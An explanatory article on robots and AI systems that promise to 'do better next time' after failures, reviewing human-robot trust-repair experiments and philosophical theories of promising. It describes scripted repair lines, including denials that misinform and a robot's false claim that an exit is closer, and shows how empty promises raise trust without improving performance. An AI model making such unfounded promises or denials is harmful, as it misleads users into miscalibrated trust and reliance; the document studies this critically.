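# Promises by robots and AI systems to do better after a failure

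## Trust, failure and the ways a machine tries to repair trust

Trust repair is anything a person or machine says or does to regain trust after a failure. People often use apologies, excuses and promises, and researchers had studied trust repair between people for years before anyone tried it with machines. It entered the robotics literature in 2015, according to *An Exploration of Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (2025). Most of the work since then comes from human–robot interaction (HRI), the field that studies how people and robots work together. In a typical experiment, a robot makes an error in front of a participant and speaks a line the researchers wrote, then the participant fills in a questionnaire about trust.

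After a failure, a machine can try to repair trust by promising to improve, for example by saying "I'll do better next time". The promise commits the speaker to performing better, which is strange coming from a scripted robot, because the robot will fail again wherever its script has it fail. How much this matters depends on what trust is and what it should be based on.

### What trust is and what it should match

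Most researchers start from a definition that comes from management theory. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. People tend to forget the vulnerability, which distinguishes trust from predictability. As Mayer and colleagues point out, a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. Cooperation isn't proof of trust either, since an employee may work smoothly with a colleague they distrust if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming them.

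Mayer and colleagues had people in mind, and they limited their definition of trust to a party that the other sees as acting of its own will, which may not include a robot arm. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, avoided the problem by using the word "agent", which can mean a person or a machine. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. HRI researchers use both definitions.

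Trustworthiness is how far people see a party as deserving trust. Mayer and colleagues split it into three parts: ability (skill at the task), integrity (honesty and sticking to principles) and benevolence (care for the other person's interests, not only one's own). The robot experiments measure these parts by asking participants for ratings. When a paper reports that a robot had high integrity, it means that participants gave high ratings to statements about the robot's honesty. The ratings don't measure what goes on inside the machine.

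Older research on automation focused almost entirely on ability, since an autopilot may break down but nobody expects it to betray them. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) describes how the focus widened as robots moved from tools to teammates, so that researchers now also ask whether people find a robot sincere and ethical. When a robot promises to do better, the listener can doubt both whether it is able to improve and whether it means what it says.

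Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour that trust guides but does not determine. An operator may trust an automated system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Trust and reliance can also both be too high or too low. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Most HRI studies record only what people report, and Rezaei Khavas warns that people claim more trust in artificial situations than they show when they have something to lose.

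Trust is warranted when it matches how well the system will perform. Lee and See call this match calibration, with overtrust on one side and distrust on the other. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets a stricter condition, counting trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses separate terms, calling trust "appropriate" when it fits the system and "warranted" when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Someone who trusts a good robot because of its friendly voice has trust that fits only by luck. For judging a promise, the match between trust and performance matters most, but the cause also matters because a promise can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy.

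### A robot that picks the wrong box

*Do You Still Trust Me?* (2021), by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, reports an experiment in which a participant and a robot load boxes onto a conveyor belt in an online simulated factory. The robot picks a box from a pile and holds it up. The participant compares the serial number on the box with the number on a screen, then approves or rejects it. The robot presents ten boxes and makes the same three wrong choices at the same points for every participant. Esterwood and Robert chose this 70% success rate because earlier work had found that automation improves performance only when its reliability is above 67%.

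*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes the simulator, which Esterwood released as open-source software called Warehouse Robot Interaction Sim. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan to use it to test joking apologies, as they describe in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*.

Each wrong box is a trust violation, an event that lowers a person's trust. It is a violation of ability, since the robot falls short at its task. In *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) distinguish this from violations of integrity, as when a robot acts against a teammate after promising not to. They also distinguish it from violations of benevolence, which involve some ill will, as when a robot undermines its teammate to serve somebody else. At the time of their review, no HRI study had explicitly examined a violation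 of benevolence.

Suppose a participant has seen enough wrong boxes to expect about seven good ones in ten, which matches the robot's actual performance. The robot picks another wrong box and says that it will do better next time, and the participant starts to expect nine in ten. The robot's performance hasn't improved, because its remaining errors are already scripted, so the participant now trusts it too much. If the participant also stops reading the serial numbers carefully, the extra trust becomes extra reliance, and the next wrong box goes onto the belt.

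That participant is invented, but the 2021 data contain a modest version of the same gap. Every robot made the same errors, and the groups differed only in the sentence that followed each error and in whether the robot was a humanoid or a mechanical arm. Ratings of integrity and benevolence differed significantly depending on that sentence, but ratings of ability did not. For instance, participants rated robots that apologised as more benevolent than robots that denied the mistake. They may have judged the robot's skill by how it handled the boxes and its character by what it said.

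This evidence is thin, and Esterwood and Robert presented it as preliminary. The 164 participants, in eight groups of 19 to 24, rated the robot's trustworthiness once, at the end. The experiment also had no group whose robot stayed silent after its mistakes (a no-repair condition), so it couldn't show whether any of the sentences worked better than saying nothing.

In a later version of the warehouse experiment, reported in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) assigned 400 people to five groups of 80. After its errors, the robot gave one group an apology, another a denial and a third a promise. With the fourth group it erred and said nothing, and with the fifth it made no errors. The errors came at boxes three, six and nine, and participants rated their trust before and after each one.

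### Four things the robot can say

HRI researchers usually sort a machine's replies to its own failure into apologies, denials, explanations and promises. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) still lists the same four. The table pairs the lines Esterwood and Robert gave their warehouse robot in 2021 with the mechanisms Esterwood describes in his 2023 overview.

| Reply | The robot's line | How it should restore trust |
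|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time." | The listener forgives |
| Denial | "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong." | The listener comes to blame something else |
| Explanation | "I see, that was the wrong serial number." | The listener understands what happened |
| Promise | "I'll do better next time and get the right box." | The listener looks ahead and forgets the error |

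The right-hand column is theory. Esterwood himself writes that the mechanisms remain largely unexplored, and some of them fit the warehouse better than others.

An apology expresses regret and admits guilt, openly or by implication. Esterwood and Robert (2023) treat it as a social ritual that shows respect to the injured person and restores the speaker's standing. An apology does not commit the speaker to doing better, so the warehouse robot could apologise sincerely, if a robot can do that, and go on being wrong three times in ten without contradicting itself.

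In a denial, the machine blames the failure on something else. Esterwood classifies denial as misinforming, since it usually depends on telling the listener something inaccurate. It also depends on there being some doubt about what happened, and in the warehouse there is very little, because anyone can see that the number on the box doesn't match the number on the screen.

An explanation is meant to help people judge the machine better by telling them why something went wrong. The warehouse line is a weak example because it names the error but gives no cause. The example in Esterwood and Robert's 2022 review fits this idea better, since the robot says it missed the object because its sensors were not calibrated.

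Esterwood says that a promise restores trust by shifting the focus from past to future behaviour, a mechanism he calls forgetfulness. It is in a sense the most direct of the four replies, because trust, as Mayer and colleagues define it, rests on an expectation about what the other party will do, and a promise addresses that expectation, though it leaves the error as it was. Anyone who accepts the promise stops using the robot's performance on the last few boxes to predict how it will handle the next one, even though that performance is the best guide available when the robot is scripted.

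Researchers don't quite agree on what a promise conveys. In the 2022 review, a promise conveys good intentions about future acts, while in Esterwood's overview it is a commitment to good future performance. Intentions and commitments differ from each other and from predictions.

Esterwood and Robert argue that none of the four replies can work unless the listener credits the robot with the right sort of mind. An apology will sound hollow to people who think the robot feels nothing, and a promise will sound automatic to people who think it cannot intend anything. By intention, Esterwood and Robert mean the effort an agent puts into changing its behaviour, as distinct from its ability to perform better. A human colleague who tries harder will often perform better, but it is much less clear what trying harder would be for the robot in the warehouse.

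### Borrowed from people and seldom tested alone

All four replies came into robotics from research on trust between people, where each has a record of restoring trust, but they have not carried over smoothly to machines. Studies of people found that the success of a denial depends heavily on whether the failure was one of ability or integrity. The two robot studies in the 2022 review that varied the type of failure found no significant difference. Esterwood and Robert suspect that the cause of the failure was too obvious in most robot experiments for a denial to be believable, though they also say that people may respond to robots differently.

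A review of research on how robots try to repair trust covers 22 studies, selected from 566 results in three academic databases. All 22 concern robots with bodies. The review excludes chatbots, so its counts don't show how people respond to a text-based assistant that promises to be more careful. Apologies appear in 12 of the studies, explanations in 5, denials in 5 and promises in 3. Other strategies, such as offering compensation or asking for help, appear in one study each. In a later online experiment, reported in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly violated its partner's trust, and compensation was the most effective repair.

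The figure of 3 covers only studies that tested a promise by itself. Researchers also combined promises with apologies in three cases and with an explanation in one. Pairing a promise with an apology is natural, since people who say sorry often add that it won't happen again. But if trust recovers after a robot has both apologized and promised to do better, nobody can tell which of the two restored it, or whether either would have been enough alone.

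*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a study of robots that deliver items to rooms, still pairs the promise with an apology: "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." In another condition, a long explanation, the robot reports that a smudge on its cameras caused the error and that a staff member has cleaned the lens, "so this won't happen again". That is also a promise, though the researchers classed the whole message as an explanation. A participant who trusted the robot more after hearing it might have been responding to the reason, the cleaned lens or the assurance.

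Of the three studies in the 2022 review that isolated a promise, one found that it repaired trust, one found that it didn't, and one found that the effect depended on how soon the robot spoke. Esterwood and Robert concluded that promises had potential and asked for more experiments that separate them from apologies. Their later meta-analysis, summarised in Hindi (2025), *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, pooled 22 studies that had a no-repair condition, with 3,763 participants. Overall, it found that attempts to repair trust worked only slightly better than saying nothing.

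## What "I will do better next time" claims

A person who hears the warehouse robot say "I'll do better next time and get the right box" can understand every word and still not know what the robot has done by saying it. Similarly, a speaker could use "You'll be more punctual in the future", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, to predict, command or threaten. Philosophers distinguish a sentence's content, which is what it describes, from its force, which is the kind of act the speaker performs with it. Searle and Vanderveken (1985), in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, compare "You will leave the room" with "Leave the room!" The two have the same content, but speakers normally use the first to predict and the second to order.

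Human-robot interaction researchers class a robot's statement "I will do better next time" as a promise, but a listener could also take it as a prediction, a statement of intention, a guarantee or a report that somebody has fixed something. The sentence contains no word such as "promise" that would settle which of these it is.

### Five readings of the same line

Suppose the robot chooses the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth picks, as in Esterwood and Robert's later experiment, and says "I will do better next time" after the sixth. Its seventh and eighth picks are right and its ninth is wrong.

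A promise puts the speaker under an obligation to the hearer to do something. If the robot has promised to bring only correct boxes from then on, it breaks the promise when the ninth box is wrong. The participant then has grounds for complaint, and only the participant can release the robot from the promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on speech acts, a speaker can withdraw a claim alone but needs the other person's permission to withdraw a promise. Liberman (2015), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, argues that someone who breaks a promise still owes the other person something. For example, someone who misses drinks with a friend to drive an injured cyclist to hospital has done the right thing but still owes the friend an explanation.

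In a prediction, the speaker expresses a belief that something will happen. Box nine makes the prediction false, but no promise has been broken. The participant can complain that the robot had no grounds for its forecast, but the robot has no obligation that the participant could release it from. Liberman's example is a diver in mid-air who shouts "I promise to hit the water!" Her prediction may be correct, but it isn't a promise, because she will hit the water whether she likes it or not.

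Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, distinguishes predictions from promises by whether the words have to match the world or the world has to match the words. He borrows Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say "bacon" but the man buys pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by crossing out "bacon", but the shopper can't. Similarly, a robot that predicted it would get a box right can correct its mistake after box nine by lowering its forecast, but a robot that promised to get one right is still obliged to do it.

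A statement of intention tells the hearer what the speaker now intends. It is false if the speaker had no such intention at the time. The failure at box nine doesn't settle whether it was false, because people with honest intentions fail too. The speaker can drop the intention without asking anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes Hobbes's remark that whoever can release himself is not bound. This explains why the hearer can object to having a false picture of the speaker's plans, but not to a change of plan as such.

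A guarantee commits someone to bear the loss if the thing fails. In the warehouse simulator, as Esterwood describes it, the team loses time when the robot selects a wrong box and a point when the team processes one. A guarantee might be an offer to restore the point. Box nine would trigger that guarantee, and only a refusal to restore the point would break it. The robot's line includes no such offer, so it fits this reading worst, but a firm that rents out the robots could offer a guarantee.

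A report describes a change that has already happened, such as a technician recalibrating the camera. "I'll do better" is literally about the future, so it isn't a report, but a listener may reasonably infer from it that someone has found the fault. On that reading, the line is false as soon as the robot says it, because the script hasn't changed. It would still be false if the robot then handled every box correctly.

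| Reading | What makes it false | What breaks it | Who can complain | Can the hearer release the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Nothing, though it may be insincere | Another wrong box | The participant | Yes |
| Prediction | Another wrong box | Nothing | A participant who relied on a groundless forecast | There is nothing to release |
| Statement of intention | Having no such intention when speaking | Nothing | A participant with a false picture of the speaker's plans | No need, since the speaker can change plans alone |
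| Guarantee | Nothing, though it may be insincere | Refusing to make good the loss | Whoever the guarantee covers | Yes, by waiving the payment |
| Report of a change | No change having happened | Nothing | Anyone it misled | There is nothing to release |

"Next time" is ambiguous, whether the sentence is a promise or a prediction. If it means the very next box, the robot does what it said after each error, because on this schedule a right box follows every wrong one, yet it still gets three boxes in ten wrong. A participant who feels let down at box nine must have taken "next time" to mean something closer to "from now on".

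### Searle's conditions for a promise

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known attempt to say exactly when someone has promised. According to Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, a speaker sincerely promises a hearer to do something, with nothing defective about the promise, if and only if all of these hold:

1. Communication is normal. Both know the language and are conscious of what they are doing, and the speaker isn't under duress, joking or acting in a play.
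2. The speaker expresses a proposition in uttering the sentence.
3. That proposition is about a future act of the speaker's own.
4. The hearer would prefer the speaker to do the act, and the speaker believes this.
5. It isn't obvious to both of them that the speaker will do it anyway.
6. The speaker intends to do it.
7. The speaker intends the utterance to put him under an obligation to do it.
8. The speaker intends the hearer to believe that 6 and 7 hold, by recognising this intention and by recognising the sentence as one that people conventionally use for the purpose.
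9. The rules of the language make the sentence a correct and sincere one to utter exactly when 1 to 8 hold.

The robot's line meets conditions 2 to 5. It describes a future act of the robot, the participant wants the robot to get the boxes right, and after a couple of errors nobody assumes it will. Searle illustrates condition 5 with a happily married man who promises his wife that he won't desert her in the next week, which will probably worry her. A robot that had made no errors might likewise worry the participant if it promised, unprompted, to get the next box right.

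Searle says that under condition 3 nobody can promise that someone else will do something, though they can promise to see that it happens. An engineer can therefore promise to see that the robot picks properly, which is a different promise from the robot's own. Who is promising when the robot speaks is a separate question.

The main difficulty is with the conditions about intention. Under Searle's account, a scripted robot's line doesn't even count as an insincere promise. To cover insincere promises, he replaces condition 6 with a weaker one, under which the speaker intends the utterance to make him responsible for intending to do the act. A liar meets this condition because he wants the hearer to take him at his word, but a robot without intentions doesn't. In the terms of J. L. Austin, who founded the study of speech acts, the robot's line would be a misfire, an attempt at a promise that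 never becomes one. An insincere promise is an abuse, meaning a real promise that falls short of the standard for promises.

On this view, whether someone has promised doesn't depend on whether the hearer believes they have. Searle mentions Dickens's Mr Pickwick, who did not promise to marry a woman because he never had the appropriate intention. By the same reasoning, a participant could be certain that the robot had promised and be wrong.

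Searle wasn't entirely satisfied with his conditions. He ignored borderline cases and promises that a speaker makes without saying so outright, which would include the robot's line. He also raised the objection that the layers of intention in condition 8 are superfluous, and that it is enough for someone who knows the language to utter the sentence seriously. He replied that the condition spells out what "seriously" means, but admitted he wasn't sure of this reply. If the objection is right, a machine has to meet fewer requirements to make a promise, although someone would still have to explain what it means for a machine to be serious.

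### Four accounts of why a promise binds

Searle's conditions do not explain why anyone has to keep a promise. Hume found it mysterious that a form of words could create an obligation, and compared it to transubstantiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the explanations into four groups, each of which would require something different of a machine.

On normative power theories, people can put themselves under an obligation just by declaring it, and they have this power because it serves important interests. Joseph Raz argues that it lets people shape their lives and cooperate. David Owens argues that it serves people's interest in having authority over what others do, so a friend who promises you a lift gives you the right to require one. For a machine to have this power, it would have to be able to take on obligations, and there would have to be some value in its being able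 to do so by declaration. Raz allows that institutions can have such powers, though he thinks their value needs a somewhat different explanation, so a machine isn't ruled out just because it isn't a human individual. On Owens's view, a promise would give the warehouse participant, who can already reject a wrong box, the right to demand a correct one. It isn't clear what that right would amount to when the other party is following a script.

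Convention theories treat promising as a practice with rules, so nobody can promise outside the practice, just as nobody can hit a home run outside baseball. In John Rawls's version, the rule is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excusing conditions hold. The speaker has to act voluntarily and deliberately, and fairness requires him to follow the rule because he has accepted the benefits of a just practice. A robot can produce the words, and a community could perhaps decide that machines can take part in the practice. But when a participant trusts the robot more, whoever sells or operates it gets the benefit, so fairness seems to place the duty on them. Hobbes's version fits machines even less well, because he thought that promises of future performance bind only where people fear punishment for breaking them.

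Thomas Scanlon objected that convention theories treat a broken promise as damaging the practice of promising and everyone who depends on it, when most people think it chiefly wrongs the person who received the promise. The objection is a good one for a promise between friends, but weaker for a sentence that a manufacturer installs in thousands of machines, because repeating it after every failure could plausibly teach people to discount such sentences in general.

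Scanlon's alternative is an expectation theory, in which the obligation comes from what the promisor leads the promisee to expect. Under his Principle F, roughly, A must do X if A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect it, knows that B wants to be sure of it, acts in order to give B that assurance and has good reason to think B is assured. B must also know about A's intentions and beliefs, A must intend B to know and know that B does, and B must know this about A. The obligation lapses if B consents to A's not doing X, or if A has a special justification.

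The participant's half of this is easy to satisfy, since people can come to expect the right boxes from a robot. For its half, the machine must know what the listener wants and aim to reassure them. A designer who writes the line to raise trust comes much closer to meeting both requirements than the machine does.

Other expectation theorists require something more, or something else, of the hearer. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a broken promise wrongs the promisee only if they lose something by relying on it. A participant who relies on the robot's promise, stops reading serial numbers and lets a wrong box through loses something in this way. For Friedrich and Southwood, a promise invites the hearer to trust the speaker, which involves some faith in the speaker's character. On this view, a listener who thinks the robot has no character cannot accept the invitation.

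Two objections to expectation theories are especially awkward for the robot. The first is Scanlon's case of the profligate pal, who has broken so many promises that nobody believes him any more. He creates no expectation, so it seems that he has no obligation, though most people would say he still ought to keep his word. A robot that says the same line after boxes three, six and nine is getting close to his position. The second objection is that the theory is circular. The natural reason to trust a promise is that the speaker is now obliged to keep it, but on this theory there is no obligation until the hearer trusts the speaker. Someone listening to a person can rely instead on experience of how people generally treat their promises, and someone listening to the warehouse robot can rely on its record of seven right boxes in ten.

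In joint commitment theories, two people make a promise together. Margaret Gilbert holds that both parties must openly express their readiness to be committed, and that each must know the other has done so. Stephen Darwall, who holds a related view, compares a promise to a gift, which the recipient must be free to refuse. A machine would therefore have to express a readiness of its own, and the hearer would need some way to answer. In the warehouse task, as Esterwood describes it, participants judge boxes and have no way to accept or refuse what the robot says. On Gilbert's account, the exchange would fall short of a promise even if a human spoke the robot's line.

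### What robot researchers count as a promise

HRI researchers haven't settled which of these acts they are studying. The definition in Esterwood and Robert's review is based on good intentions, so it describes something close to a statement of intention. Esterwood's own definition is based on commitment, which makes it a promise in Searle's sense, or something near it.

The wording varies as well. The sample line in Esterwood and Robert's review is "I promise I'll do this correctly next time." It specifies a definite result and uses the verb "promise", which Searle considers one of the strongest ways to show commitment in English. The warehouse robot's line lacks that verb. The delivery robot's assurances say that the same kind of failure will not happen again, and one also reports that the lens has been cleaned. A finding about one of these lines may not hold for the others.

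The three studies that tested a promise by itself got different results. They used different tasks (moving packages, military reconnaissance and leading people in an evacuation) and possibly different kinds of promise, and three studies are too few to show which difference mattered.

The definition also affects what a later failure means. If the robot fails again at box nine, a participant who took the line as a statement of intention sees another error of ability, while one who took it as a promise also sees the robot break its word, which Esterwood and Robert would class as a violation of integrity. The questionnaires in the warehouse studies, with three items on trust and nine on trustworthiness, measure how much people trust the robot, so two participants could give the same score after understanding the line differently. Asking them afterwards what they thought the robot had committed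 to would help.

### How much better is "better"?

Suppose a robot picks the wrong box 20% of the time, promises to do better, and then picks the wrong box 19% of the time. Taken literally, it has done better. Searle's conditions don't obviously exclude this reading, since he lets people promise a series of acts or a continuing state, and the hearer would prefer 19% to 20%. On Scanlon's theory the speaker has almost certainly failed, because obligation depends on what the speaker knowingly led the hearer to expect, and someone who hears "I'll do better" expects more than one fewer wrong box in a hundred. Scanlon's answer seems closer to how people use the phrase, but it doesn't supply a threshold. A fall to 2% would satisfy nearly everyone, and people would disagree about some rates between 2% and 19%, with no fact to settle the matter.

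Nobody in the warehouse could notice the error rate drop from 20% to 19%. If errors occurred at random, which they don't in the scripted version, the robot would get through ten boxes without a mistake about 11% of the time at a 20% error rate and about 12% of the time at 19%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test, an engineer would need roughly 25,000 boxes before the change and another 25,000 after it.

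The result on a single box can also be misleading. Right after an error, a robot with a steady 20% error rate has an 80% chance of getting the next box right, so its promise to do better next time will usually come true even though nothing has changed. A robot that an engineer has improved, from a 20% error rate to 5%, will still get the next box wrong one time in twenty.

"Better" also doesn't specify what should improve. The simulator shows participants both a score and the time they take on each box. A robot that picked just as many wrong boxes, but faster, would have improved on time, and a designer could defend the promise on those grounds, though the participant would be unlikely to accept that.

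The promise "I'll get the right box" is much less vague. Anyone can check it by comparing two serial numbers, and one wrong box breaks it. It is also riskier to make, because a robot with any error rate above zero will eventually break it, and it is hard to say whether a speaker can honestly promise a result it doesn't fully control.

"I'll ask for help when I need it" instead commits the robot to a way of acting when it is likely to fail. Searle and Vanderveken distinguish a conditional promise, which a speaker makes only if some condition holds, from an unconditional promise to do something if a condition holds. The robot's promise is most naturally the unconditional kind. The robot commits itself now, and if it never needs help, it has kept its word without doing anything. It can also pick a wrong box without breaking the promise, provided it asked first. But "need" is vague. Every wrong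 box shows in hindsight that the robot needed help, but if the camera misread a digit and the software did not flag the reading as uncertain, nothing would have prompted the robot to ask. A designer could make the promise exact by replacing "when I need it" with a condition the robot can measure, such as the software's confidence in its reading of the serial number falling below 90%.

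## How far a promise restores trust before it is tested

Any effect a promise has on trust by itself should be easiest to see before the speaker next attempts the task, when the listener has only the earlier failure and the promise to go on. Robot researchers took many of their expectations from an experiment on people, in which the promise came from a stranger who had just kept all the participant's money.

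### A promise from someone who kept the money

In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a trust game. In each round the participant received $6 and could keep it, pass it to a partner or split it, though hardly anyone split it. Passing the $6 tripled it to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. Passing therefore made the participant vulnerable to the partner, as Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust requires. Participants risked real money, because the researchers paid everyone their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

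The partner was fictional, and the researchers had set it in advance to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants learned of these decisions even in rounds when they had kept their money. Before round three, some participants received a handwritten note in which the partner gave its word and added, "I will always return $9 every round, including the last one." Others received an apology, both messages or neither.

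In round three, when nobody had yet seen the partner return anything, the promise raised the probability of passing by an estimated 58 percentage points over silence. The gap shrank to 35 points in round four, 15 in round five and 7 in round six, when it was no longer statistically significant. By then, the people who had received no message had watched the partner return $9 several times. In the long run, the estimated gap is zero. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a promise signals an intention to change, and that after enough rounds the partner's actions show the same intention. The apology alone did not significantly speed up the recovery.

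A promise may do more than save time. Outside the laboratory, someone who has lost money to a stranger twice will usually stop handing it over, and so never find out that the stranger has reformed. The 58 points in round three could therefore decide whether the two keep dealing with each other. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that their design made trust easier to rebuild, because everyone saw the partner's decisions whether or not they had passed any money.

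Half of the participants had also received notes from the partner before the first two rounds. In the first note, the partner offered to return $12. After keeping everything, the partner wrote in the second that it really would return $12 this time. These participants were 35 points more likely to pass in round two than people who had received no notes, even though they knew that the first offer was false. When the partner then made a promise before round three, it raised their probability of passing by only about 7 points, 51 points less than for people who had received no lies. When no further message followed, the lies also lowered the long-run probability of passing by 37 points, even though the partner had played several honest rounds.

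At the end, participants rated their partner's honesty, integrity and reliability, and how much they trusted it, on a seven-point scale. Among people who had received no false notes, those who got the promise gave an average rating of 4.77, against 3.48 for those who got no message. Both groups had seen exactly the same behaviour, so the kept promise seems to have improved the partner's reputation, even though by round six the two groups were passing at almost the same rate.

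Some features of this game don't carry over to robots. The partner promised an exact sum and could fulfil the promise simply by deciding to. The partner had also chosen to keep the $18, which makes the offence a poor model for a robot misreading a serial number.

### "Next time" and "this time"

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested a robot's promise on people they recruited online. They expected it to work, as a promise had in Schweitzer and colleagues' study. They described the participants in that study as forgiving an honest mistake, but this is too lenient, because the partner had returned nothing twice.

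In a study by Robinette and colleagues, participants followed a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. For most of them, the robot took a needless detour through another room. Then a fire alarm sounded, and the participant had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed towards an unmarked exit, while an ordinary exit sign pointed to another exit about as far away. The main measure was reliance, meaning how many people followed the robot, rather than questionnaire answers.

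In the emergency, 71% of the people whose robot had taken the direct route followed it, compared with 24% of those whose robot had taken the detour and said nothing about it. In one group, the robot displayed a speech bubble on arrival at the meeting room that said "I promise to be a better guide next time." In another, it displayed "I promise to be a better guide this time" when the alarm went off.

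The promise made during the emergency was the one that worked, although later summaries disagree about which did. It brought the share of people who followed the robot to roughly the level of the robot that had never gone wrong. The promise made on arrival did not raise that share significantly above that of the robot that said nothing. An empty speech bubble during the emergency had no significant effect, so the late promise did more than draw attention to the robot.

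Robinette and colleagues advise robots to wait to make the promise until the person next has to decide whether to trust them. They suspect that "next time" sounds unreliable because it may never come, whereas "this time" refers to a situation the listener is already in. They may be right, but the experiment changed the wording and the timing together, so it can't separate their effects.

The early and late promises also differed in a way to which the researchers give little weight. Between the arrival and the alarm, every participant had to answer whether the robot had done a good job of guiding them. People who got the early promise answered after reading it, so they had to think about the detour again before the emergency. People who got the late promise had already answered when they read it. If promises work by turning attention from the past to the future, as Esterwood proposes, the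 question may have turned the first group's attention back to the past.

The promise groups were also small, with 25 people for the early promise and 33 for the late one, going by the totals in the statistical tests. A test with 25 people could easily miss a moderate benefit. Robinette and colleagues also excluded 131 of the 450 participants because they couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards. That was a sensible check, but it limits the result to people who noticed and remembered the promise, and in a real fire many might not.

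In another condition, the robot said "This exit is closer" instead of making a promise. This also worked, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one. Participants didn't check whether the claim was true.

### Higher marks for care than for skill

Most of the other robot studies asked people to rate the robot, and a promise raised its ratings for benevolence more clearly than its ratings for competence. In Esterwood and Robert's 2021 warehouse study, the robot that promised to get the right box next time received the highest benevolence ratings of the four robots. It scored significantly higher on benevolence than the robots that explained or denied their errors, and significantly higher on integrity than the robot that apologised. The study had no robot that stayed silent after an error, however, so the promise could have ranked first even if all four replies did little to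 restore trust.

The robot's appearance may matter too. Among each robot's replies, participants rated a mechanical arm's integrity highest after the promise, but a humanoid's lowest after the same promise. The individual differences weren't significant, so this is a hint at most. Perhaps people hold a robot that looks human more strictly to its word, and by the time they rated it, the robot had already failed twice after promising to do better.

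*Promises and Trust Repair in UGVs*, a 2023 paper by Esterwood, Ali and colleagues, describes an experiment with unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), which are robots that drive themselves. Twenty people each sat in a driving simulator, played a simple game for bonus money and monitored two of these vehicles through their cameras. When a vehicle met an obstacle, it asked the participant to take the wheel. Each vehicle failed once by stopping where there was no obstacle, without asking for help. For half of the participants, it then said "I promise I'll ask for help when I need it next time", and for the other half it said nothing. Neither vehicle made that error again, so the promise was never broken.

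The people who heard the promise rated the vehicles' benevolence 1.37 points higher than those who didn't, after adjustment for their earlier attitudes and experience. They rated ability only 0.06 points higher and integrity 0.33 points higher, and neither difference was significant. They rated overall trustworthiness 0.59 points higher, just short of significance.

Each group had only ten people, and the statistical model adjusted for four other characteristics, which is a lot for a sample of 20. The plausible effects on perceived ability range from a drop of 0.77 points to a rise of 0.89, so the promise may have changed people's view of the vehicles' skill without the study detecting it. The benevolence result is stronger, but Esterwood and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

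A promise might understandably affect ratings of care but not ratings of skill. When a person says "I'll ask for help next time," listeners usually hear some concern for whoever has to deal with the consequences, but they learn little about how good the speaker is at the task. The vehicle, however, spoke only because the experimenters had put its listener in the group that hears a promise. Ratings of care changed most, though they had the least basis in the machine. For someone deciding whether to leave a vehicle unwatched, its ability to detect when it needs help matters more than how considerate it sounds.

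The effect of a promise also depends on how the listener feels about robots. In *Having the Right Attitude* (2022), Esterwood and Robert asked 100 people how much they would enjoy working with a robot before giving them the warehouse task. They drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new experience contradicts what they already believe. Someone who likes robots feels this discomfort when one fails. A promise can relieve it by suggesting that the good opinion was right after all, whereas an apology confirms that the robot was at fault. So they expected promises and explanations to work better than apologies and denials on people who liked robots. Attitudes did affect how well the replies worked, and they affected promises the most. An average over people who like robots and people who don't could therefore hide quite different reactions to the same reply.

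Belief that the robot has intentions seemed even more likely to matter, since a promise is supposed to express an intention. In the 400-person warehouse experiment, participants first rated how capable the robot seemed of feeling, and how capable it seemed of things like planning and self-control. The researchers predicted that the robot's replies would work better on people who credited it with intentions, but found no evidence of that. People who thought the robot could feel responded better to its apologies and denials, but this belief made no significant difference to how they responded to its promises.

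The researchers suggest that someone who thinks a robot acts intentionally also blames it more for the error. The listener would then be more willing to believe the promise but less willing to forgive the mistake, and the two effects could cancel out. Or perhaps questions about planning and self-control are too general, because a person can think that a robot plans its movements and still doubt that it can improve its own vision.

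### A model update that never happened

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, used a picture-labelling AI with no body instead of a robot. Half of the 300 participants saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were easy to identify, such as a rectangle or a horse. Others were nearly impossible, such as a markhor (a wild goat) or a "Pyrangle" (an invented shape). The AI labelled each picture, and the participant said whether the label was accurate. Participants got no feedback, so they could catch the AI's mistakes on the easy pictures but had to guess on the hard ones.

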